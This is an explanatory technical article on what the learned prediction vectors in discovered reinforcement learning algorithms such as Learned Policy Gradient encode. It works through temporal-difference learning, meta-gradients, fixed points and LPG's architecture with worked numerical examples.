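# What the learned predictions in discovered reinforcement learning algorithms encode

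## Value functions, bootstrapping and learned update rules

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error from numerical rewards. The core of each algorithm is an update rule, which uses the program's experience to change its parameters. For most of the field's history, people wrote these rules by hand. Nearly all of the rules make the program learn a prediction as well as a behaviour. The designer decides in advance what the prediction means, and it is usually how much reward the program will receive in the future.

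A small line of research uses optimisation to find the update rule instead of designing it by hand. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) introduced Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), and Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) followed with DiscoRL. In both systems, the agent outputs a vector of predictions with no meaning assigned in advance, and the discovered rule determines what they represent. The predictions might be ordinary forecasts of reward, something new, or nothing that anyone can name.

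### States, rewards and values

The learner is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. At each time step, the agent is in some state, such as the position of the pieces on a board. It takes an action, receives a single number as a reward, and moves to a new state. The agent's policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Many tasks consist of episodes, such as single plays of a game, with a new episode starting after each one ends.

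What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward for every step of delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the third step counts for 0.81. The closer γ is to 1, the more weight the agent gives to later rewards. The choice of γ reflects how much the designer cares about the future, but it also affects how easily the agent learns. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) note in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* that a γ below 1 often gives better results even where the distant future clearly matters, especially early in training.

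The value function of a policy gives the expected return from each state if the agent follows that policy from there on. Values depend on the policy, so the same chess position has different values for a grandmaster and a beginner. According to the Bellman equation, the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus the discount factor γ times the expected value of the next state.

### Learning from the next prediction

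The obvious way to learn a value is to play the episode to its end, add up the discounted rewards, and move the estimate towards the total. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) illustrates an alternative with a forecaster who estimates each day the chance of rain on Saturday. On Monday the forecaster gives a 50% chance and on Tuesday 75%. A method that learns from the outcome waits until Saturday, then moves Monday's forecast up or down depending on the weather. A temporal-difference method raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is in. Sutton traces the idea to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which adjusted its evaluation of a position by comparing it with its evaluation of the next one.

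A chain of three states shows the arithmetic. The agent always moves from A to B, from B to C, and from C to the end of the episode. The only reward is a 1 on leaving C. With γ = 0.9 the true values are 0.81 for A, 0.9 for B and 1 for C, but the learner starts with an estimate V of 0 everywhere. After each step it applies this rule:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the next state and α is the step size, 0.5 in this example. The update moves the estimate towards the target, R + γV(s′). The whole expression in brackets is the temporal-difference error.

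In the first episode, V(A) and V(B) stay at 0 because the reward and the next estimate are both 0, while V(C) moves halfway to its target of 1, to 0.5. When the agent steps from B to C in the second episode, the target for V(B) is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so V(B) rises from 0 to 0.225. That step gives no reward, so V(B) rises only because V(C) rose earlier.

| Estimate | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
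| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After episode 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After episode 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After episode 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| In the long run | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Building a target from later predictions is called bootstrapping. It lets learning start before the outcome is known, but as long as V(C) is wrong, the target for B is wrong too.

A target can also include several real rewards before it uses an estimate. The two-step target for A in the second episode is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.405, whereas the one-step target was 0. An n-step target is the sum of n discounted rewards plus γⁿ times the estimate for the state n steps later. Longer targets depend less on estimates that may be wrong and more on the random outcomes of a single run. TD(λ), also from Sutton's paper, takes a weighted average of the targets of all lengths, with weights that shrink by a factor of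 λ for each extra step. It is the one-step rule above when λ = 0 and uses the full return when λ = 1, though a value in between often works best.

### Why short pieces of experience need bootstrapping

Bootstrapping is unnecessary in a three-state chain, where the whole episode fits in memory, but an agent that learns from fragments of long episodes needs it. The agents that Oh and colleagues trained in 2020 updated after every 20 steps, while most of their training episodes lasted between 20 and 2,000 steps. If γ is 0.995, one of the settings in that work, and the agent earns the same reward at every step forever, the first 20 steps contribute just under 10% of the return and the rest comes from beyond the fragment.

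A rule that only adds up the rewards inside the fragment cannot distinguish a move that leads to a reward 300 steps later from one that leads to none. A prediction at the fragment's last state can stand in for the rewards that come after it, if the prediction carries information about the distant future.

*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2020) describes a small test of bootstrapping that uses the game Catch. A pellet falls one cell per step down a grid, and the agent slides a paddle along the bottom row, at most one cell per step. Catching the pellet earns 1, missing it earns −1, and there are no other rewards. The researchers gave the learner fragments of three steps. An agent that looks only three steps ahead will start moving too late for some pellets, so perfect play requires learning from a prediction about events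 beyond the fragment. The learner had no hand-written bootstrapping rule, so it had to find one.

### Actor and critic

A value estimate does not by itself pick an action. Some algorithms, such as Q-learning, estimate a value for every action and take the highest. The systems at issue here descend from a different arrangement, the actor-critic, in which the actor is the policy and the critic is a separate prediction that helps to train it. In a common version called A2C, each update adds up three terms:

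(g − V(s)) ∇log π(a|s) + b(g − V(s)) ∇V(s) + c∇H(π)

Here ∇ is the direction in which to change the parameters to increase whatever follows it, g is the target, and b and c are fixed weights. The first term makes the action just taken more likely if the target is above the critic's estimate, and less likely if it is below. The term with b moves the critic's estimate towards the target. The term with c pushes the policy towards more varied actions, so that the agent keeps exploring.

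In the earlier chain, now with the option of turning back at B, the agent goes on to C when V(B) is 0.225 and V(C) is 0.75. The target is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, which is 0.45 above V(B), so going on becomes more likely. If V(C) were 0, the same step with the same reward would have a target of 0, which is 0.225 below V(B), and going on would become less likely.

The critic's predictions can greatly affect what the agent does, but only through the policy update. Overwriting the critic's outputs in an agent that has stopped learning doesn't change how it plays. However, when the actor and critic share layers of a neural network, training the critic also changes features that the actor relies on. This can help or hurt the policy even if the policy update never uses the critic's predictions. It doesn't happen in an agent that stores its policy and predictions as separate entries in a table.

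Actors, and some critics, output probability distributions, which require three standard tools:

- Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the sum, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
- Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p, measures how spread out a distribution is; it is 0 when one option has all the probability and largest when all options are equally likely.
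- Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), measures how far a distribution P is from another distribution Q; it is 0 only when the two match, and swapping P and Q generally changes the answer.

When the critic outputs a distribution instead of a single number, the update reduces the divergence between that distribution and a target distribution, rather than the squared difference used for an ordinary critic.

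### A rule inside a second loop

Every rule so far has settings that somebody had to pick, such as γ and λ. Xu and colleagues proposed in 2018 to learn them while the agent learns, using two nested loops. Call the agent's parameters θ and the rule's parameters η. The inner loop is ordinary training: the rule takes some experience and turns θ into new parameters θ′. The outer loop then measures how well θ′ does on fresh experience and asks how that measure, J, would have changed had η been slightly different. The chain rule of calculus gives the answer:

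dJ/dη = dJ/dθ′ × dθ′/dη

This works because the usual updates are smooth functions of their settings, so one can differentiate through the act of learning.

In the three-state chain, suppose η is γ itself. The update at B in the second episode set V(B) to 0.5 × γ × 0.5 = 0.225, so V(B) rises by 0.25 per unit of γ. Suppose the outer loop scores the result by its squared distance from the undiscounted return, which is 1. At V(B) = 0.225, this error changes by −1.55 per unit of V(B). The product of the two rates is about −0.39, so raising γ reduces the error, and the outer loop increases γ slightly.

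Here the outer measure was prediction accuracy. For an agent that acts, the natural measure is the return it later receives, and the meta-gradient is the gradient of that return with respect to the rule's parameters. Agents train for a few updates with the rule held fixed, then gather new experience. The outer loop then adjusts the rule in the direction that would have increased their return, and the cycle repeats.

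Even with so few settings to adjust, the outer loop can make a prediction differ from the textbook value function. In one of the 2018 experiments, states with a small steady reward alternated with states whose rewards were pure noise. Xu and colleagues let γ vary by state, and the outer loop, which scored accuracy, learned a high γ at the steady states and a low one at the noisy states. This cut the return off where it carried no information. The critic still learned to predict a sum of future rewards, but the discount depended on the state.

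In 2020, Xu and colleagues went much further by replacing the formula and its adjustable settings with a neural network, the meta-network, which takes a piece of experience as input and outputs the target directly. They had it output a target rather than a whole loss function because they hypothesized that an update that always moves towards something is less likely to diverge. In ten runs on Catch, the agents exceeded the best score possible with three steps of look-ahead and reached perfect play. The outer loop had therefore learned a form of bootstrapping that nobody had built into the update rule.

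In that method, though, the outer objective also scored the critic against a conventional return, so a critic that predicted something else would have been penalized. LPG's rule sets targets for the predictions as well as the policy, but no term in its outer objective compares those predictions with a return.

As Oh and colleagues point out, a prediction has no effect on the policy until the update rule uses it, which makes the search for a rule harder. In an agent that keeps its policy and predictions in separate tables, the rule sets a target for a prediction, and the update changes that prediction. The changed prediction can affect the policy, and therefore the return, only at a later update. An outer loop that looked only one update ahead would compute a meta-gradient of exactly zero for everything the rule does to the predictions. Looking several updates ahead fixes that, but the optimisation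 must still find something worth predicting and a way to use it at roughly the same time.

Value functions are one solution that people found to the problem of what a critic should predict. The outer loop maximises return, so any other prediction that helped agents earn as much would score equally well. This leaves open what the critic would predict if the outer loop determined its predictions.

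## How a bootstrapping target gives a prediction its meaning

Nobody labels the predictions in a discovered algorithm, but the update rule gives each one a target. If an agent keeps its policy fixed while updating its predictions, they may settle at values that further updates leave unchanged on average, which are a fixed point of the rule. A natural proposal is that a prediction means whatever its target makes it converge to.

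Ordinary value functions already get their meaning this way. In the chain from A to B to C, each target contains only one reward and one estimate, but only the true values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 match all their targets. The predictions therefore come to forecast the discounted sum of future rewards, even though the rule doesn't contain that sum.

*Temporal-Difference Networks* (Sutton and Tanner, 2015) names the two descriptions of a prediction. An extensive definition states how the prediction should relate to future data, such as "the expected discounted sum of rewards". A TD definition states how it should relate to other predictions, as the Bellman equation does. Textbooks give both definitions for value functions, but researchers studying a discovered rule start with only the TD definition, in the form of a trained network, and have to work out the extensive one.

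### Other signals in place of reward

Replacing the reward with another signal changes the forecast but not the mechanism. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, call the result a general value function. The designer chooses a signal x to add up, a policy, a probability γ(s) that the sum continues after reaching state s, and an amount z(s) to add if it stops there. The target is:

x(s′) + γ(s′)q(s′) + (1 − γ(s′))z(s′)

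If x is 1 on every move of a game and z is 0, the prediction q converges to the expected number of moves left. The sum can also stop at a point where the real episode doesn't. In the paper's example, a racer's spouse cares less about when the race ends than about when the racer gets home for dinner.

Successor features apply the same idea to several signals at once. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) describe each step by a list of features φ and train a vector ψ towards φ + γψ(s′). Each entry converges to the expected discounted total of one feature. If the features count food and water, and the reward is 1 per unit of food and 2 per unit of water, the value is the food entry plus twice the water entry. When the agent gets thirstier, only the weights on the two entries need to change.

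When each feature marks a visit to one state, ψ holds the expected discounted number of visits to every state. Starting from A in the chain and counting the current visit, these are 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.81 for C. Multiplying each by the reward for leaving that state (0, 0 and 1) and adding the results gives A's value of 0.81 again.

### Distributions of returns

The target can also contain more information about the return than its average. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues, 2019) analyses methods that learn the whole probability distribution of the return. The exact target takes the distribution at the next state, multiplies every possible return by γ and adds the reward. An agent can't store an arbitrary distribution, so practical methods keep a summary of it.

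The categorical method fixes a grid of possible returns and learns a probability for each. A shifted return usually lands between two grid points, so the method splits its probability between them. For example, the grid in the chain could be 0, 0.5 and 1. At C the return is certainly 1. At B it is certainly 0.9, which is not on the grid, so the target puts probability 0.8 on 1 and 0.2 on 0.5. At A the errors compound, and the fixed point puts probability 0.02 on 0, 0.34 on 0.5 and 0.64 on 1.

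The average at A is still exactly 0.81, but the spread is spurious, because nothing in this chain is random. Rowland and colleagues prove that the categorical method gets averages right as long as the returns stay within the grid, and that its other errors shrink as the grid gets finer. Still, these predictions converge only to an approximation of the distribution of returns.

A more drastic mismatch appeared when they tried to learn expectiles, which generalise the mean in the way that quantiles generalise the median. Their naive version treated the expectiles at the next state as if they were sample returns, and after repeated updates the learned distribution collapsed to a single point. They had intended the outputs to be expectiles, but this target trained them to be something else. They fixed this by constructing a distribution with the right expectiles at the next state, applying the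 reward and discount to that distribution, and computing the expectiles of the result.

Some quantities, such as the median return, cannot be the exact fixed point of any self-contained target. Suppose the next state is equally likely to be X or Y, with median returns of 0 and 1 respectively. If X gives 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 otherwise, while Y always gives 1, the median return from the current state is 1. If X always gives 0, while Y gives 1 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, it is 0. The medians at X and Y are the same in both cases, so no formula can compute the current state's median from them.

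Rowland and colleagues call a set of statistics Bellman closed if its values at a state can be computed from the reward, the discount factor and its values at the next state. The mean is closed, and so are the mean and variance together. Among finite sets of statistics that are averages of some function of the return, they prove that only the moments (the averages of the return, its square, its cube and so on) and sets equivalent to them are closed. *Bellman Unbiasedness* (2024) adds that no extra statistics can make quantiles closed, but that some statistics the earlier theorem doesn't cover, such as the maximum, can be closed. A discovered rule's predictions might therefore only approximate a familiar statistic.

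### Predictions about predictions

In all these cases a prediction bootstraps from later values of the same kind of quantity. Sutton and Tanner's temporal-difference networks drop that restriction. In their example, the target of one prediction is the next value of an observed bit. The target of a second prediction is the next value of the first, so the second forecasts the bit two steps ahead. A chain of 25 such predictions reaches 25 steps ahead. On a seven-state random walk, after 50 steps of experience, the chain's error at 25 steps ahead was 0.129, compared with 0.297 for a method that waited for the actual outcomes.

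Other targets in the same example are harder to put into words. One node predicts the average of an observed bit and another node's discounted forecast of a different bit, both taken at the next step. Unrolling the definition gives half the chance of the first bit appearing next, plus half a weighted average of the second bit from two steps ahead onwards. Sutton and Tanner point out that such descriptions get harder to state as more nodes build on one another, although the predictions remain completely defined.

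### A linear rule for a vector

A small linear rule shows how a vector of unlabelled predictions could come to hold either familiar values or something else. Let r(t) be the reward on the step that begins at time t, and let y(t) be a vector of two predictions. The rule has the target

c·r(t) + Γ·y(t+1)

where c is a list of two numbers and Γ (capital gamma) is a two-by-two matrix. The list c determines how a reward enters the vector, and Γ determines how the next prediction carries back to the present one. Replacing y(t+1) with its own target gives c·r(t) + Γ·c·r(t+1) + Γ²·y(t+2). Repeating the substitution forever gives the fixed point, provided that the powers of Γ die away:

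y(t) = the expected sum of Γᵏ·c·r(t+k) over k = 0, 1, 2, …

A reward of 1 that is k steps away contributes Γᵏ·c. If c = (1, 1) and Γ multiplies the first coordinate by 0.9 and the second by 0.5, a reward of 1 two steps away contributes (0.81, 0.25). The coordinates are then ordinary value functions with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5.

For the other case, take c = (1, 0) and let Γ turn the vector by a quarter of a circle and shrink it to 0.9 of its length:

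Γ = 0.9 × [0, −1; 1, 0]

The semicolon separates the rows. A reward two steps away now contributes −0.81 to the first coordinate, and a reward four steps away contributes +0.6561. The table also lists a rule in which the second coordinate predicts the discounted sum of the first coordinate's future values.

| Delay of a reward of 1 | Two discounts | Quarter turn | Prediction of a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
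| 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (0.9, 0.5) | (0, 0.9) | (0.9, 1) |
| 2 | (0.81, 0.25) | (−0.81, 0) | (0.81, 1.8) |
| 3 | (0.729, 0.125) | (0, −0.729) | (0.729, 2.43) |
| 4 | (0.6561, 0.0625) | (0.6561, 0) | (0.6561, 2.916) |

The quarter-turn prediction is a stable, linear forecast of future rewards, but unlike an ordinary value function, it gives some positive rewards a negative weight. It therefore measures the timing of rewards. If the agent earns 1 on every step forever, its ordinary value at a discount of 0.9 is 10, but the first quarter-turn coordinate is only about 0.55 because rewards at different delays offset one another. If the agent earns 1 now and on every fourth step after that, the ordinary value and the first quarter-turn coordinate are both about 2.91.

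*Predicting Periodicity with Temporal Difference Learning* (De Asis, Bennett and Sutton, 2018) builds this kind of prediction on purpose. It uses a complex number as the discount factor, which is equivalent to shrinking and rotating a pair of predictions. It shows that the resulting values perform a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence into its regular cycles. In one test, an agent moved around a ring of 20 states, where the reward combined cycles of 2, 4, 5 and 10 steps. With discounts of magnitude 0.9 at 64 different angles, the agent's predictions revealed those cycles.

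The last column of the table also has a published counterpart in Schlegel and White's *Predictions Predicting Predictions*, which works out how stacked predictions weight future rewards. With a discount of 0.9, the second coordinate gives no weight to an immediate reward and the most weight, about 3.87, to rewards nine or ten steps away. Stacking more layers moves the peak further into the future.

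The matrix is only an illustration, since real discovered rules are nonlinear. With a nonlinear target, a reward's contribution can depend on its size and on the other rewards around it. *General non-linear Bellman equations* (2019) studies a hand-written example that replaces γv in the usual target with (v + 1)^γ − 1, for positive v. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the next step gives 0.87 instead of 0.9, and a reward of 10 gives 7.7 instead of 9, so the rule discounts large rewards more steeply. The rule still has a single fixed point, but that fixed point isn't an expected discounted sum of rewards.

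### When the fixed point exists

The linear rule has exactly one fixed point, equal to the sum above, if the spectral radius of Γ is below 1. The spectral radius is the largest magnitude among the matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it scales its eigenvectors. The two-discount matrix has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, and the quarter turn has eigenvalues 0.9i and −0.9i, so both have a spectral radius of 0.9. The condition is the same when transitions between states are random, because averaging predictions over next states cannot enlarge them.

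The condition works because each update brings any two sets of predictions closer together, so they all converge to the same values. For ordinary value functions, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) derives existence, uniqueness and convergence from this property, using Banach's fixed-point theorem. In the vector case, some coordinates may not shrink at every step. The second coordinate in the last column of the table grows for several steps before its weights eventually decay to zero, even though both eigenvalues of its matrix are 0.9.

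Even an example with one prediction and one state, which always leads back to itself, shows what can go wrong. Each update below replaces the prediction with its target.

| Γ | Reward per step | Predictions, starting from 0 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1, 1.9, 2.71, … | Converges to 10 from any start |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, … | Stays at whatever number it starts from |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, … | Grows forever; no fixed point |
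| −1 | 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | Cycles around a fixed point of 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 1, 2.1, 3.31, … | Diverges, although −10 is a fixed point |

The cycle would die out if each update moved the prediction only part of the way to its target, but the cases that grow would still grow. The last row also shows that a fixed point is not enough to give a prediction meaning. The number −10 satisfies the equation, but updates move the prediction away from it, and it is not a discounted sum of positive rewards.

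When the prediction stays at its starting number, its final value reflects how the agent was set up, not the environment. Nonlinear rules can cause the same problem less obviously. One example is the target tanh(2y), where tanh is a smooth function that maps any number to between −1 and 1. A prediction that starts slightly above 0 climbs to about 0.96, and one that starts slightly below falls to about −0.96. Both end points are stable, so the rule alone does not determine which one the prediction reaches.

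Predictions can avoid such feedback by not bootstrapping from themselves. *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) learns a separate value for each number of steps ahead and builds each on the one before, so the ten-step value builds on the nine-step value. The matrix for such a chain has a spectral radius of 0, so the sum ends after finitely many terms. LPG has no comparable safeguard. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their learned rule could in principle cycle or diverge, though the predictions they tested converged.

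Even a well-behaved fixed point is specific to one policy. The agent's policy changes as it learns, which moves the fixed point, so the predictions may lag behind it for much of training.

### Why a single coordinate may have no meaning

A fixed point gives meaning to the vector as a whole, but the individual coordinates may be arbitrary. For example, the rule with two discounts could store the sum and the difference of the two values instead of the values themselves. It would then need a new list, c = (2, 0), and a new matrix, [0.7, 0.2; 0.2, 0.7]. A reward two steps away would contribute (1.06, 0.56), which is 0.81 + 0.25 and 0.81 − 0.25.

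Neither new coordinate is a value function at any single discount factor. But if the policy update used the first old coordinate, it can use half the sum of the new ones instead and get the same number. An agent that stores its predictions in a table and starts from matching predictions will then take the same actions and receive the same rewards as before. Someone who examined the new coordinates one at a time could easily miss the two value functions, which are immediately visible in the old ones.

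Successor features can be chosen with the same freedom. Barreto and colleagues require only that some weighted sum of the features equals the reward, so one can apply any invertible linear transformation to the features and adjust the weights to compensate.

Some mixtures do affect how a neural network learns, because changing the scale of its outputs also changes how fast training moves them. Reordering the entries has no effect, as long as the connections into and out of them move too. LPG's prediction vector has 30 entries, so each version of the rule has 30! (about 2.7 × 10³²) equivalent orderings. There is therefore no reason to expect the seventh entry in one training run of the meta-network to match the seventh entry in another. An entry may still resemble a familiar quantity, but the rule doesn't depend on that resemblance.

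Reversible linear mixing of the predictions does not change the eigenvalues of the matrix in their bootstrapping target. The sum-and-difference matrix still has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, so the two discount factors can be recovered and the predictions are a mixture of two ordinary value functions. The quarter turn has complex eigenvalues, so no such mixing can turn its predictions into a pair of ordinary value functions.

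### Three senses of "encode"

A claim that a prediction vector encodes value can mean that value is the fixed point, that someone can decode value from the vector, or that the update rule uses the value information in it. Any of these can hold without the others.

In the fixed-point sense, a prediction means the value that the rule drives it toward, but a particular agent may never reach that value. In *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, Kearney and Pilarski (2019) trained two predictors of a robotic arm's elbow angle with the same signal, discount factor and learning method, but different representations of the arm's state. One predictor's output rose and fell before the angle did. The other's followed the current angle, yet had a lower measured error. Neither the shared target nor the error was enough to tell what each predictor had learned.

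A probe, which is a small model trained to read value from a prediction, can succeed even when the ordinary value function isn't the fixed point of the update rule. In the three-state chain, the quarter-turn rule gives (−0.81, 0) at A, (0, 0.9) at B and (1, 0) at C. The lengths of these vectors are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, which are exactly the ordinary values, so a probe could recover them perfectly. This match depends on there being only one reward. With a reward of 1 now and another two steps later, the ordinary value is 1.81, but the vector is (0.19, 0) and its length is 0.19.

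Whether the agent uses a prediction depends on what the rest of the rule does with the vector. Suppose the two-discount rule adjusts the policy using only the coordinate with a discount of 0.5. The other coordinate still converges to an exact value function with a discount of 0.9, but overwriting it would not change how the agent learns. Kearney and Oxton, in *Making Meaning* (2019), argue that general value functions have no meaning independent of any other process. This notion of meaning is stricter than the fixed-point one, in which a number's meaning is the quantity it tracks, whether or not anything uses it.

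In LPG, a smaller network compresses all 30 entries of a prediction vector into a single number before the main network processes it. Two vectors that compress to the same number have the same effect on the targets, so a probe could detect differences between them that LPG doesn't use.

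## How Learned Policy Gradient decides what an agent predicts

In each state, an agent that learns with LPG outputs a policy and a prediction vector y of 30 numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Oh and colleagues chose this format partly because methods that learn distributions of returns had been successful. One of these, the categorical method, assigns probabilities to a grid of returns. LPG keeps the list of probabilities but drops the grid, so the 30 entries have no assigned meaning at first.

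### From a fragment of experience to two targets

After every 20 steps, the meta-network processes the latest fragment of experience. It receives the following inputs for each step:

- the reward
- a flag that marks the end of an episode
- the discount factor γ
- the probability that the policy gave to the chosen action
- the prediction vectors at the current state and the next state

The small network φ first compresses each prediction vector to a single number. The main network is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries memory from each item to the next. LPG's LSTM has 256 units and runs backwards from the last step of the fragment to the first, so its output for a step can depend on later events in the fragment but not on earlier ones. Programs often compute returns in the same order, because each return equals the next reward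 plus γ times the return that follows.

The memory resets wherever an episode ends, so rewards from one episode cannot affect the targets in the previous one. In preliminary experiments, this reset improved results in new environments by making it harder for the rule to exploit patterns specific to one environment.

For each step, the LSTM outputs a policy signal π̂, which is a single number, and a target ŷ for the prediction vector. The agent then changes its parameters θ in this direction:

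Δθ ∝ E[π̂ ∇log π(a|s) − α_y ∇D(y(s)‖ŷ)]

The first term is the policy update from A2C, with π̂ in place of g − V(s). The second term, weighted by α_y, moves the prediction vector towards its target by reducing the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them. Unlike A2C, the formula has no entropy term to keep the agent exploring, so the rule has to do this through π̂.

The order of y and ŷ in the divergence affects the values the predictions converge to. Suppose a prediction has two entries and its target is equally often (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5). If the target comes first, as is usual in distributional methods, the best prediction is the ordinary average, (0.7, 0.3). LPG puts the prediction first, so the best prediction is the geometric average rescaled to add up to 1, which is (0.75, 0.25). An entry in LPG's vector therefore may not converge to the average of its targets, although the meta-network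 can learn to choose targets that compensate.

### An ordinary critic in LPG's format

LPG could in principle learn a standard value function. In a simplified version where y has two entries, the first entry could hold the value and φ could pass it on unchanged. In the three-state chain, suppose the agent steps from B, where y is (0.225, 0.775), to C, where y is (0.75, 0.25). The LSTM could multiply C's value of 0.75 by γ = 0.9 to get 0.675, output ŷ = (0.675, 0.325), and set π̂ to 0.45, the difference between 0.675 and B's value of 0.225. A2C would use the same target and policy signal.

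Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, note that LPG's update can represent A2C. It cannot represent PPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy and reuses each batch of experience several times. The outer loop could therefore discover an ordinary critic, but the LSTM could also compute many other targets from the same inputs.

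### Why the rule is hard to find

The rule must both put useful information into y and learn to use it. A toy model shows why this is hard for gradient-based search. Let u be how strongly the rule writes information about rewards into y, and let w be how strongly π̂ responds to y. If the benefit to the agent is u × w, the gradient with respect to u is w, and the gradient with respect to w is u. When u and w are both 0, both gradients are 0, even though setting u and w to 1 would help. A real meta-network starts with random weights, so it gets some gradient signal, but the signal is weak because early predictions contain little useful information.

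The rule has to use y because the fragments are short. Each update carries information back by at most 20 steps, so if a reward is 300 steps away, a table-based agent needs at least 15 updates before that reward can affect its policy signal. Between updates, y has to hold that information.

### What the outer loop optimises

Oh and colleagues trained the rule on 960 lifetimes in parallel. A lifetime is one agent's entire training in one environment, and each agent learned from 64 copies of its environment at once. The outer loop adjusted the rule after every five updates. Training the rule took about 10 billion steps of experience and roughly 24 hours on a 16-core TPU, Google's specialised AI chip.

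The intended objective is the return at the end of a lifetime, but differentiating through a whole lifetime would take too much memory. In the tabular grid worlds, a lifetime has about 2,300 updates, so a window of five updates covers roughly 0.2% of it. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that cutting the calculation short helps prevent exploding or vanishing gradients but also biases the result. A change to the prediction targets may get little credit if it helps the agent only many updates later.

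*Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (2021) proposes a way to take later training into account without differentiating through more updates. The agent continues training beyond the window, and the resulting parameters serve as a target for the parameters at the end of the window. LPG had no such mechanism, but it could still build up long-range predictions because each window started with the y the agent had learned earlier in its lifetime.

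LPG's meta-training does use ordinary value functions. Oh and colleagues computed the meta-gradient with A2C, so they trained conventional critics to help estimate how good the updated policies were. The rule never receives these critics' outputs, and the outer loop never compares y with them. But the search for an alternative to value functions still depended partly on conventional value estimates to evaluate the rule.

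### The training environments

The rule trained on 15 small environments, five of each of these kinds:

- **Tabular grid worlds** contain objects worth 1 or −1. Collecting an object may end the episode, and some objects later reappear. The objects' locations stay fixed throughout a lifetime, and the agent stores its policy and predictions in a table.
- **Random grid worlds** move the objects in every episode. There are too many possible states for a table, so the agent uses a neural network.
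- **Delayed chains** last between 5 and 50 steps. The first action determines whether the episode ends with a reward of 1 or −1, and later actions have no effect.

The longer chains test bootstrapping directly. In a 50-step chain, no 20-step fragment contains both the first action and the final reward, so information about that reward has to pass through y at least twice to reach the first action. Two of the five chains also give random rewards of 1 or −1 along the way, so in them a rule that credited the first action with later rewards in the same fragment would be learning from noise.

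### Regularisers and step sizes

Even with these environments, Oh and colleagues found meta-training unstable. They added four terms to the outer objective to steer the search towards better-behaved rules:

| Term | Weight | What it restrains |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the policy (rewarded) | 0.01 or 0.02 | Agents that settle on one action too early |
| Entropy of y (rewarded) | 0.001 | Predictions that put nearly all their weight on one entry |
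| Squared size of π̂ (penalised) | 0.001 | Large changes to the policy |
| Squared size of ŷ (penalised) | 0.001 | Aggressive prediction targets |

These terms change the rule but do not appear in the agent's own update. The two terms for predictions do not include reward, but they favour some encodings over others. The sum of the squared entries in a 30-entry distribution is 1 if a single entry has all the weight and 1/30 if the weight is spread evenly. Both terms therefore slightly penalise the rule for giving a state a single sharp label. Removing the regularisers hurt meta-training, which is evidence about whether the predictions matter but not about what they contain.

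Early in meta-training, a poor rule could also make an agent's policy completely deterministic, which could make the meta-gradients explode. The researchers restarted the agent's lifetime whenever this happened. It happened a few times at the start and stopped as the rule improved.

Another problem was that the same π̂ can be too large for one agent and too small for another, depending on their learning rates. Two environments could therefore push the rule in opposite directions even if they agreed about what to predict. Oh and colleagues used a bandit, a simple method for choosing among options while learning how well each one works, to pick each agent's learning rate and α_y. The probability of choosing a setting was proportional to:

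exp[(R + 0.2/√N)/0.1]

Here R is the average final return over the last 10 lifetimes with that setting, and N is the number of lifetimes that have used it. The N term gives rarely tried settings a bonus. If two settings have been used equally often and their returns are 0.8 and 0.6, the first is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to be chosen.

The bandit works only during meta-training, because it needs many lifetimes in the same environment. For the Atari video games, the researchers chose these settings by hand. They also subtracted a baseline from π̂, which slightly improved the results. This baseline was a separate prediction of the average policy signal in each state. Unlike y, it had a meaning that people specified.

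### What the inputs allow y to mean

The meta-network receives the probability of the action the agent took, but not the action itself or the agent's observations. This lets the same rule train agents in environments with different observations and actions, from a nine-action grid world to an Atari game. The missing information also limits what the rule can train an agent to predict.

In the earlier successor features example, separate predictions tracked food and water. If food and water gave the same reward and didn't otherwise affect LPG's inputs, LPG could not set separate targets for them. The agent can tell them apart and may give them different prediction vectors, but LPG receives no signal that identifies which is which. LPG also cannot train y to forecast whether the agent will turn left, because its inputs don't identify which action is "left". It could train y to forecast how many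 steps remain in the episode or how confident the policy will be, since it receives termination flags and action probabilities.

A reviewer of the paper by Oh and colleagues argued that these inputs implicitly force the prediction to be roughly a value function, which would make the result closer to rediscovery than discovery. The architecture partly supports this objection. At the end of a fragment, the rule's only information about the more distant future is φ(y) at the next state, which is a single number. The quarter-turn rule from the previous section needs two numbers from the next state. A network could in theory pack two numbers into one, but this would probably be hard to do accurately with a network as small as φ.

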